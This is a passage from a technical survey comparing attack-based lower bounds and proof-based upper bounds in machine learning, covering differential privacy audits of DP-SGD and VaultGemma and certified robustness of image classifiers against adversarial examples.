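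The approximation has to be accurate far out in the tail, because ε depends on events about as rare as δ, here 0.00001. At four standard deviations from the mean, Agrawal and colleagues estimate the error in the probability at about 0.00000002, some 400 times smaller than δ. The estimate isn't a strict limit, because their theorem leaves a remainder of unknown size that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. But the next term of the series is only about 10^-10 for their settings, so the remainder is probably too small to matter.

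I would worry more about the data.<br>

An event that happens once in 100,000 cases is unlikely to appear among a few thousand scores. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of the absent canaries with the predicted bell curve and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had too few scores to judge. The audit therefore extrapolates the part of the curve that determines ε. The 6.65 figure also accounts for chance by resampling the scores, a method that reaches its stated confidence only as the number of canaries grows. A more cautious calculation, valid for any number of canaries if the scores are Gaussian, gave smaller bounds.

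The 6.65 figure is a credible lower bound if the program clips gradients and adds independent Gaussian noise. But auditors often want to test whether the program does this, and if it adds some other kind of noise, the figure could be too high.

### What counting guesses cannot reveal

More canaries would not necessarily bring the guess count up to 8. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, worked out the accuracy of the best possible guesser for the case δ = 0. An audit with many runs approaches the true ε if the auditor picks the right pair of datasets and keeps going. A one-run audit may never get there, for reasons that they illustrate with three algorithms that have no privacy at all, so that ε is infinite:

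- One algorithm publishes a single record, chosen at random. An auditor who has to make many guesses knows nothing about the other records, so the accuracy falls towards 50%.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise nothing. The best accuracy is 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%, because a single run will probably miss the disaster.
- The last takes records that are each 0 or 1 and publishes only whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other records can work out the missing one with certainty. The one-run auditor has randomized all of them and can do no better than a coin flip.

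A one-run audit provably approaches the true ε if and only if the number of canaries that the output exposes at almost the full ε grows without limit. Randomized response meets this condition because it treats every record separately. DP-SGD adds gradients together, so one canary's gradient can hide another's, and most canaries in a typical run leak less than the worst case allows.

Agrawal and colleagues give each canary its own parameter, which stops the canaries from obscuring each other's effects but limits their number to the number of parameters. In a small test with 1,000 parameters and a proven ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues got an average lower bound of 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight per parameter. Beyond some point, adding more canaries weakened the bound. Keinan and colleagues also propose revealing the correct answer for each canary after the guesser has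 made its guess, which makes later canaries easier to guess. They prove that the audit remains valid with this change, but have tested it on DP-SGD only for a single step using all the data.

Their limits apply to audits that count right guesses. Agrawal and colleagues get past them by assuming the shape of the noise.

### Language models

Audits of language models have left a wider gap. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned several small models with a proven ε of 4, and the highest lower bound they got from one run was 1.29, which requires about 86 correct guesses out of 100. They also report results at a stricter confidence level of 99%, where even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown an ε of only about 3.

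The attacker sees only the probabilities that the finished model assigns to tokens, which are pieces of text. The auditor creates 1,000 canaries, each a string of random tokens followed by one secret token, and includes half of them in the training data. The resulting bound depends heavily on how the secret token is chosen. Averaged over two datasets and two fine-tuning methods, it was 0.09 when the secrets were drawn at random and 0.97 when they were tokens newly added to the model's vocabulary, which appear nowhere else in the data.

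Canaries with new tokens are also easier to detect in models trained without privacy protection. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, the attack detected 49.6% of canaries with new tokens and 4.2% of canaries with random tokens, both at a 1% false positive rate. Developers who test for memorization with random canaries may therefore greatly underestimate it.

The audits also needed favourable training conditions. In the main experiments, the model saw each canary about 100 times. When it saw each one about once, the lower bound was 0. The bound was also 0 when the model learned to predict the whole text, as in pre-training, instead of only the secret token. We can therefore infer little from the 1.29 about how tightly anyone could audit the pre-training of a large model, and the zeros are not evidence that such training is private.

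### How the gap depends on the attacker

The table sorts the audits by what the attacker sees.

| Audit | Data | Training runs | Attacker sees | Attacker controls | Lower bound on ε | Upper bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and others, 2021 | Empty dataset | Thousands | Every step | Gradients and all data | Nearly the upper bound | Various |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Ordinary datasets | 2 | Every step | Gradients | Nearly the upper bound | Various |
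| Guess counting, rerun by Agrawal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Every step | Gradients | 3.33 | 8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Every step | Gradients | 6.65 | 8 |
| Keinan and colleagues | Canaries only | 1 | Every step | Gradients | 0.49 to 0.62 | 2 |
| Cebere and colleagues, canary in every step | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | Final model | Gradients | About the upper bound | Various |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | MNIST | 200 | Final model | One image, starting parameters | 6.48 | 10 |
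| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10 | 200 | Final model | One image, starting parameters | 4.96 | 10 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | MNIST | 200 | Final model | One image | 3.41 | 10 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | CIFAR-10 | 200 | Final model | One image | 0.69 | 10 |
| Steinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Final model's loss | Images | 1.3 | 4 |
| Panda and colleagues | Conversations (PersonaChat) | 1 | Token probabilities | Short texts | 1.29 | 4 |

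Each kind of attacker exists in practice. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, a participant can see the intermediate models. Anyone who downloads a published model sees only the final one, and users of an online service see only its answers. The upper bounds in the table all come from accounting that allows for an attacker who sees the intermediate models.

The rows differ in both their statistics and their attackers, so only some comparisons are fair. Cebere and colleagues' attacker sees only the final model but still closes the gap by inserting gradients. This suggests that the attackers who had to use real images did badly mainly because it is hard to find an image that produces the worst possible gradients, and less because they couldn't see the intermediate models.

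Cebere and colleagues have the attacker pick one parameter before training, add a canary gradient of the full length C for that parameter at every step, and check afterwards how far the parameter has moved. In a network with far more parameters than there are images in a batch, ordinary gradients are spread across so many parameters that they barely move any single one, so the canary's effect stands out. The lower bound then matches the upper bound, which means that hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection to a record that takes part in every step. In a network with only 68 parameters, the attacker first had to simulate the training to find a parameter that ordinary examples barely move.

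A gap appeared between the lower and upper bounds when the canary was included only in every 5th or every 25th step. Noise accumulates over the steps in between and may hide the canary, but a better attack might still detect it. To find out, Cebere and colleagues studied a simplified one-parameter model in which the canary is included only in the first step and the attacker designs the loss. This loss pushes the parameter at full strength in one direction if it is above a threshold and in the other if it is below, so a small change in the first step affects all the later ones.

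When batches are large relative to the noise, this attack reaches the upper bound, so no proof that covers every possible loss can give a smaller ε in that case. When batches are small, the lower bound settles between zero and the upper bound. The true ε may then be smaller than the proven one, but one attack falling short doesn't prove that it is.

A smaller ε for hidden intermediate models has been proved only under restrictive conditions. The main results cover convex losses, such as that of logistic regression, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. With a convex loss, the privacy loss of a record used once shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T after T further training steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses. A proof exists for these, but Cebere and colleagues consider its conditions unrealistic, for instance that the parameters must stay within a bounded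 region. A smaller ε has therefore not yet been proved for ordinary networks. A proof for large batches would have to rule out losses like the one Cebere and colleagues designed, and nobody knows whether a real network's loss can behave that way.

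## What the gap between the bounds tells us

The width of a gap doesn't show what caused it. Call the proven upper bound U and the reported lower bound L. Three values that nobody can observe directly normally lie between them:

- ε*, the true value against the attacker that the proof assumes
- ε′, the true value against the attacker that the audit imitates, who is usually weaker
- A, the value that the audit's particular attack would show with unlimited trials

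The gap is then a sum of four parts:

U − L = (U − ε*) + (ε* − ε′) + (ε′ − A) + (A − L).

| Part | Cause | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| U − ε* | Loose proof | Better accounting |
| ε* − ε′ | Proof and audit assume different attackers | A proof for the weaker attacker, or an audit with the stronger one |
| ε′ − A | Weak attack | A better canary or membership test |
| A − L | Too few trials | More models, or statistics that get more out of each |

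An audit by Modi and colleagues shows how far the causes of the gap can be separated. They trained 1,000 models on MNIST with a proven ε of 10, half of them with a blank image as the canary, and got a lower bound of 4.01. With that many models and the Gaussian formula, an attack that exposed the full ε of 10 would give a lower bound of about 8.5, so the limited number of trials explains at most about 1.5 of the gap of 6. A loose proof explains almost none of it, because audits that give the attacker everything the proof allows have come close to the upper bound for this kind of training. The remaining 4.5 or so may be partly because a blank image is a poor canary and partly because this attacker sees only the finished model. Dividing it further would require a better attack or a new proof.

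The 4.01 is also generous, since Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on the same models they used for counting. If the auditor uses half of the models only to choose the threshold, the lower bound falls to 2.31. If the auditor also drops the assumption of Gaussian curves, it falls to 0.89. The same 1,000 models therefore give a gap of 6 or 9, depending on how strict the statistics are. Better statistics can also reduce the number of trials needed. Agrawal and colleagues get a larger lower bound from 100 canaries than earlier one-run methods get from almost 2,500.

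For other kinds of training, the bound from the proof may be the loose one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers and names the lack of tight proofs for shuffled batches as one of the main obstacles to tighter audits. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) addresses the difference between attackers with proofs for those who know less than the worst case allows.

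The proof and the audit may also define the harm differently, in which case the lower bound can exceed the upper bound without either being wrong. Most software reports the ε for adding or removing a record. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who already knows that your record is in the data and wants to learn its content, such as its label. The lower bounds from its audits exceeded the reported ε but stayed within the ε calculated for replacing a record, which can be up to twice as large.

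### Where in the gap the true value lies

Even when both bounds concern the same attacker and the same harm, they establish only that the true value is between them. If ε is between 4 and 10, the bounds give no reason to think it is closer to 7 than to either end. The 95% confidence applies only to the lower bound. Judging one end more likely requires other evidence. There is some for DP-SGD, because better audits have repeatedly moved the lower bound towards the upper one. When a new gap appears there, it is therefore reasonable to suspect first that the attack is too weak. Researchers have no such record for an algorithm they have audited only once.

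We also can't rank two models whose intervals overlap. If one model's ε is between 1 and 8 and another's is between 3 and 4, either model may leak more.

The width of a gap also means little unless we know where the bounds lie. The gap is equally wide when ε is between 0 and 1 and when it is between 7 and 8. In the first case, the limit on an attacker's accuracy at guessing whether a record is present lies between 50% and 73%. In the second, it lies between 99.91% and 99.97%, so the narrow gap only shows that the most exposed record has almost no guaranteed protection. A narrow gap can also show that a classifier performs badly under attack, as with the digit classifier whose error rate under attack lies between 52% and 64%.

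### A filter that defeats the audits

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues published a change to DP-SGD that lowers the audited ε and leaves the proven one exactly where it was. The program watches for examples that the model seems likely to memorize, and stops using them:

1. Whenever an example enters a batch, the program gives it a score. The standard score is the largest single number, ignoring signs, in the example's clipped gradient.
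2. After each pass through the data, the program drops the five highest-scoring examples of each class.
3. A dropped example contributes a gradient of zero for the rest of the training.

Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. It tends to remove canaries early, because blank or mislabelled images produce unusually large gradients.

The proof covers only datasets that differ in a single record, and one person's example can change which other examples the program drops. The proof still applies because Modi and colleagues prove that dropping the k highest scores from both datasets never increases the number of differences. For example, suppose one dataset has examples with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and its neighbour lacks the 9. After the program drops the highest scorer from each, the first dataset has 7, 4 and 2 left, and the second has 4 and 2. They still differ in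 only one record, which is now the 7 instead of the 9.

The argument requires each example's score to depend only on that example and the current model. If the score also depended on, say, the average gradient, adding one example would change every example's score, and the two runs could differ in many of the examples they drop.

Accounting then works as before, since the pair of datasets may change between steps, as long as the two remain neighbours and the order of the examples doesn't matter.

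With a proven ε of 10, audits that plant one image and see only the finished model gave these lower bounds:

| Canary | Dataset | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image altered to mislead the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
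| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |

The filter reduced accuracy on new MNIST images from 98.6% to 97.9%. The filter doesn't always bring the lower bound to zero. In another experiment with a blank image on MNIST, the lower bound was still 0.59, and on a set of shopping records the filter left a clear signal and reduced accuracy by more than four points.

Modi and colleagues write that these results could mean either that the filtered algorithm's true ε is smaller than the theory predicts, or that current audits have a "blind spot" and researchers need new audits.

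The true ε can hardly have fallen against the attacker in the proof. That attacker may choose the whole dataset and every gradient, so it can add a thousand decoys to the canary's class, each with a gradient of length C that changes only one parameter. The canary's gradient has the same length but changes two other parameters equally, so its largest entry is about 0.71 × C. The program then uses up its quota on decoys and keeps the canary to the end, so the canary leaks as much as in ordinary DP-SGD.

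Modi and colleagues ran a related attack with 500 copies of a canary gradient just below the filter's threshold. It gave a lower bound of 27.26 with or without the filter. In another attack, two groups of canaries cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group, which raised the lower bound from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures cover hundreds of records at once, so they don't contradict a proven ε of 10 for one record.

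The question is open for an attacker who can supply only images and sees only the finished model. Modi and colleagues tried to design an image that evades the filter. Their best result only delayed the image's removal from about the 6th of 100 passes to the 17th, and the resulting canary was weaker than the original. This is some evidence that the true ε is smaller against such attackers, but it comes from one modest attempt by the filter's own designers. The filter also has a quota that attackers can use up. When 500 mislabelled images were present, it missed about a quarter of them. An obvious next test would be to hide one canary image among many decoys.

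### When developers optimize the lower bound

Modi and colleagues propose the audited lower bound as a goal for algorithm designers, alongside the proven upper bound. But a lower bound can fall because the model leaks less or because the attack has stopped working. A program that deleted every blank image would get a perfect result from audits that use blank images, without making anyone's data safer. The filter is far more general than that program, but a lower bound of zero looks the same for both.

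With the filter, we know only that the leak is between 0 and 10, whereas before we knew it was between 3.7 and 10. This doesn't show that the model improved, but anyone who treats the lower bound as an estimate of the leak will conclude that it did.

Failed attacks can make a defence look much more private than it is. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five earlier defences whose only supporting evidence was that attacks on them had failed. They adapted the attack to each defence, aimed it at the most vulnerable examples and found about ten times as much leakage as standard evaluations had shown. Standard evaluations understate leakage partly because they average over a whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that publishes whether one particular person is in the data. That person has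 no privacy, but over a dataset of N people, any attack's detection rate exceeds its false positive rate by at most 1/N, so the algorithm appears more private as the test includes more people.

The filter did well against one attack from that study, which uses only the predicted labels to get around defences that disguise the model's confidence. In Modi and colleagues' reproduction, the attack detected 28.5% of the canaries in a model with such a defence, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only 0.95% in a filtered model. The filter also keeps the proven upper bound, which the five defences never had, so users still have the protection of ordinary DP-SGD if a new attack defeats the filter.

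A lower bound for canaries doesn't measure what else the filter removes. Modi and colleagues tested the filter on digits in two colours. It removed all the digits in the unusual colour when they made up 0.5% of each class. When they made up 25%, it removed 3% to 4% of them and about 1% of the rest. Unusual examples are easier to memorize, so a developer who wants a low audit result has a reason to train on fewer of them.

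### VaultGemma and the texts that occur more than once

For Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, the proof and the attacks concern different quantities. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that Google trained the model from the start with DP-SGD, with a proven guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They also took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed small deviations. The earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, had all shown some.

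*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports nearly the same test on different texts. The test used 14,460 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage occurs there at least five times, and its first half is always followed there by the same second half. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, while Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on a similar mixture of data without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, the rates were 9.8% and 13.6%.

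The comparison probably slightly overstates the effect of private training, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice the size of VaultGemma and larger models memorize more. However, Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, reached 10.7%. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they can't tell how often each passage occurs in it. Some completions may be good guesses, but one was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks random and which no model could guess.

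None of this contradicts the proof, which limits the influence of one sequence. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, and that their sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a text that appears in k sequences, the general rule, which Pradhan and colleagues give, multiplies ε by k and δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). Suppose that a model trained without a certain text would complete it with a probability of one in a billion. The proof then allows the following:

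| Sequences that contain the text | ε for all of them together | Highest probability of completing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 49% |
| 11 | 22 | No limit |

If five documents contain a text and each enters the training data seven times, the text appears in at least 35 sequences, and at that number the proof no longer limits anything. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model's answers essentially don't draw on a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but that it can generally supply one that many sequences contain. They add that per-user protection would be better wherever developers can tell which data belongs to which user. A person whose phone number is on eleven web pages may get no protection from a per-sequence guarantee.

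The two extraction results are also compatible with each other. With no hits in a million independent samples, we can be 95% confident that the average rate is below about 3 in a million. Texts that the model completes 7.6% of the time could therefore make up at most about 40 in a million of Google's samples.

An extraction rate, whether 7.6% or zero, gives no lower bound on ε, because nobody has measured how often a model trained without the same texts would complete them. Neither test used canaries, so VaultGemma has a proven upper bound of 2 on ε but no lower bound above zero.

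### Fixing the test before release

*Two numbers from VaultGemma* (Dreben, 2026) proposes that developers commit to their privacy tests before they release a model, as medical researchers register the outcomes they will measure before they see a trial's data. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases* gives a more detailed proposal, in which the developer signs a document containing the formal claim, the details an expert needs to check the accounting, and the tests the developer accepts as meaningful. For each test, the document states how testers choose the texts, how many queries they may make and what counts as a hit. Outsiders who run a test publish a signed result, marked either as a lower bound on ε or as evidence of leakage.

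This would stop developers from running many tests and reporting only the flattering ones, but they could still register an easy test. Google could have registered its own million-sample test, and the result would still have been zero.

Developers who know a test in advance can aim their work at it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model a developer who knows where an auditor will look and reduces harm mainly there. The audits in their model measure harms such as error rates for different groups, not ε. In one example, three harms start at 1 each. If the auditor treats them alike, the developer reduces each to 0.84. If the auditor concentrates on the most important harm, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and the other two only to 0.95. The auditor may prefer the second result, even though total harm is 2.59 rather than 2.51. These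 numbers depend on cost curves that Burnat and Davidson chose, so they illustrate the incentive but don't measure it.

It may be better to fix the rules for counting, such as the number of canaries, the confidence level and the way of choosing thresholds, and let testers use any attack they like. Disclosing technical details is the part of Dreben's proposal with the clearest benefit. *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal* lists six details that Google hasn't published, including the clipping length C and the exact version of the accounting software. Google could publish them without changing the training.

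Outsiders would still be unable to run the strongest audits, which need canaries in the data before training starts. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit finished models by comparing texts known to be in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, with texts known not to be. Old and new pages also differ in other ways, such as subject matter, and an auditor who corrects poorly for those differences could mistake them for a leak.

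For VaultGemma, the most useful test to specify in advance would sort texts by how many training sequences contain them and compare the model's completions with those of a model trained without those texts. The results would concern the same quantity as the table above. Google would have to run the test or release the counts, because outsiders don't know how often each text occurs.

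## Image classifiers: attacks and robustness certificates

Most proofs about image classifiers must analyze the trained network itself, unlike the privacy proofs for DP-SGD. The gap between the bounds from attacks and the bounds from proofs is also often far wider than it is for DP-SGD.

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. In the most common threat model, the attacker may change every pixel value by at most r. A typical choice is r = 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, or about 3% of its range. The harm quantity H(r) is the share of test images for which at least one allowed change makes the model misclassify the image. Changing nothing is also allowed, so H(0) is the ordinary error rate. H(r) cannot decrease as r grows.

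The lower bound on H(r) is the share of images with a successful attack, and the upper bound is the share without a proof of robustness. The gap between the bounds is the share of images with neither a successful attack nor a proof.

### Attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses gradients as training does, but changes the image instead of the network's parameters:

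1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the allowed changes.
2. Compute how the loss depends on each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel value has moved by more than r, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network misclassifies the image or the steps run out.

A made-up network with two pixels shows how this works, and the proofs below use it too. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the two pixels in units of r, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The network first computes z₁ = d₁ − d₂ and z₂ = d₁ + d₂. It then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others as they are, to get a₁ and a₂. The output is the wrong class's lead over the right one:

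lead = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5.

The network misclassifies the image if the lead is above 0. For the unaltered image, it is −2.5.

Suppose PGD starts at d₁ = 0.3 and d₂ = 0.1 and moves in steps of 0.5. Both z₁ and z₂ are positive, so the lead is 2d₁ − 2.5. PGD raises d₁ to 0.8 and then to 1.3, which step 4 cuts back to 1. The lead is now −0.5, and the attack has failed. If PGD starts at d₁ = −0.5 and d₂ = 0.1 instead, z₁ and z₂ are both negative, both ReLUs give 0, and small changes to d₁ and d₂ don't affect the lead. PGD never moves, and the lead stays at −2.5. Attackers therefore restart PGD from many random points.

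AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks from 2020, runs several methods that need no tuning and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. One method searches by trial and error instead of using gradients, which helps when a network's misleading gradients cause PGD to fail.

### Intervals, straight lines and case splits

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, applies interval arithmetic to a network layer by layer. Melis and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and half-width. A layer transforms the centres as it would ordinary inputs, and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights.

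In the example, d₁ and d₂ have centre 0 and half-width 1. For z₁, the centre is 0 − 0 = 0 and the half-width is 1 + 1 = 2, so z₁ lies between −2 and 2, and so does z₂. After the ReLUs, a₁ and a₂ lie between 0 and 2. The lead is at most 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is above 0, so IBP can't certify the image. The bound is loose because a₁ and a₂ can't both equal 2, since a₁ = 2 requires d₂ = −1 and a₂ = 2 requires d₂ = 1.

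CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. If a ReLU's input could be either negative or positive, CROWN replaces the ReLU with one straight line above it and another below it. For inputs between −2 and 2, the upper line is (z + 2)/2, which touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. Adding the upper lines for the two neurons gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (d₁ − d₂ + 2)/2 + (d₁ + d₂ + 2)/2 = d₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

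Since d₂ cancels out, the lead is at most 0.5. When a neuron lowers the wrong class's lead, CROWN uses the line below the ReLU, which may have any slope from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN optimizes these slopes to tighten the bound.

No other choice of lines would certify this image. Over the range from −2 to 2, no straight line above the ReLU is lower than (z + 2)/2 anywhere, and at d₁ = 1 both neurons can lie on their upper lines at once, which gives a lead of 0.5. Every method that replaces each neuron separately with a convex region (one without dents) has this limit, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier. Semidefinite relaxations, which Maleki and Adibi used as their slower verifier, can handle several neurons together, but they need far more computation.

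Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem according to the sign of a neuron's input:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ is 0 and a₂ is at most 2, so the lead is at most −0.5.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ equals d₁ − d₂. With the upper line for a₂, the lead is at most 0.5, so this case needs another split.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then a₂ is 0 and a₁ is at most 2, so the lead is at most −0.5.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then a₁ + a₂ equals 2d₁, so the lead is again at most −0.5.

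| Method | What it shows about the largest lead |
|---|---|
| PGD from the bad starting point | At least −2.5 |
| PGD from the good starting point | At least −0.5 |
| IBP | At most 1.5 |
| CROWN | At most 0.5 |
| Branch and bound | At most −0.5 |

The attack and the last proof agree, so the largest lead is exactly −0.5 and the image is safe.

### How far exact verification reaches

A network with n undecided neurons can have 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers settle many cases together, as with z₁ ≤ 0 above, but exact verification remains NP-hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Each network encodes a logical formula, and its inputs stand for the formula's true-or-false variables. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half rejects any input that isn't exactly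 0 or 1. A successful attack exists only if some choice of variables makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

In the competition, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's straight lines with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A deliberately simple program, which runs PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without case splits, settled 46%.

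α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when it settled 2,575 problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The networks covered the same range of sizes in both years:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
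| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The 94% depends heavily on which problems the organizers accept, and almost a third of those involve the tiny sentence classifiers. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and some VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

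### Training a network to be provable

Proofs fail almost completely on most networks not trained with proofs in mind, even networks that withstand attacks well. Melis and colleagues show this with pairs of networks that have the same seven-layer architecture. The first network in each pair, the teacher, learns to classify training images that PGD has altered. This adversarial training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

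They then train the second network, the student, with a method they call AD-CERT. Its loss has two parts, which have equal weight for r = 8/255. The first compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the original. The second is IBP's upper bound on the student's worst-case loss.

Melis and colleagues run AutoAttack on every image that the student classifies correctly. If the attack fails, they try to certify the image with IBP, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound, spending up to 1,000 seconds per image. At r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstands AutoAttack on 41.99% of images. The student withstands it on only 36.69%, but the verifier certifies 35.84%. So the student's H(r) lies between 63.3% and 64.2%, while the teacher's lies between 58.0% and about 100%.

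The 100% is an extrapolation, because Melis and colleagues tried to certify only the first ten images for each teacher and failed on all of them. Since AutoAttack breaks the teacher on 58% of images, perhaps four of those ten could have been certified. A full run might certify some images, though probably not many.

| Images | r | Teacher's error without attack | Teacher's H(r) | Student's error without attack | Student's H(r) |
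|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.53% | At least 1.03% | 0.75% | 1.45% to 1.47% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.57% | At least 6.17% | 1.15% | 5.36% to 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 11.3% | At least 27.6% | 20.8% | 31.6% to 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.5% | At least 58.0% | 46.3% | 63.3% to 64.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 53.2% | At least 66.8% | 59.9% | 68.9% to 71.8% |

At r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training for certification cut the gap between the lower bound from attacks and the upper bound from proofs from about 42 percentage points to less than 1. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 73.55% to 53.69%, and AutoAttack succeeded against the model more often. Choosing between the two networks by the size of the gap would therefore favor the one that makes almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered images.

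We can't tell whether the student is also less robust in the worst case, because unknown attacks might break more of the teacher's images. Those attacks would have to break at least another 5.3% of all test images to make the teacher as bad as the student. The student's narrow interval also applies only to the 10,000 test images. For new images of the same kind, chance adds about one percentage point in either direction, which is more than the width of the interval.

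Closing the gap doesn't always make a model worse. On MNIST with r = 0.3, the student fails on at most 6.02% of the test images and the teacher on at least 6.17%, so the student is certainly more robust on these images, by a small margin.

SortNet, a different kind of network, does better at r = 8/255. It limits by design how far its outputs can move when the pixels change, so a certificate only has to compare the right class's lead with r. According to the figures that Melis and colleagues cite, SortNet fails on at most 59.6% of images, so it is certainly more robust than the AD-CERT student. The teacher could be at most 1.6 points more robust than SortNet. However, SortNet classifies only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly, so it loses nearly as much ordinary accuracy as the student.

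The accuracy loss is smaller when r is small. Ladner and colleagues list a network with the same basic architecture, trained with a method that predates AD-CERT, that classifies 83.54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at r = 2/255. Both figures are higher than the AD-CERT student's.

They also list a wider version of this network with a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If we count every image that is neither certified nor timed out as a failure, H(r) lies between 25.4% and 39.7% for the wider network and between 27.4% and 34.0% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. Ranking networks by certified accuracy alone tends to favour those that are easy to analyse.

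IBP is the loosest of the bounds but works best in training. Networks trained against tighter linear bounds usually end up with worse certified accuracy. One explanation, cited by Melis and colleagues, is that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the parameters change, which makes them harder to minimize. Training against IBP also pushes the network towards parameters for which IBP is accurate, so the gap shrinks partly because the network is simpler to analyse.

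### Certificates and random seeds

Certified accuracy can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random training seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST by ordinary methods, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At r = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

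The choice of r explains much of this. The average certified share falls from 81.6% at r = 0.006 to 22.3% at r = 0.008. At that rate, 28.9 points correspond to a difference in r of only about 0.001. The networks therefore differ much less in the size of the changes they tolerate than in the share of images certified at one particular r. When the task was to recognize frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

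Certified training gives steadier results, but improvements from one method to the next are often small. With three seeds at r = 8/255, Melis and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.15 points for AD-CERT and 0.90 for MTL-IBP, an earlier method. AD-CERT's average certified accuracy was only 0.73 points higher, so three seeds are weak evidence that it is the better method.

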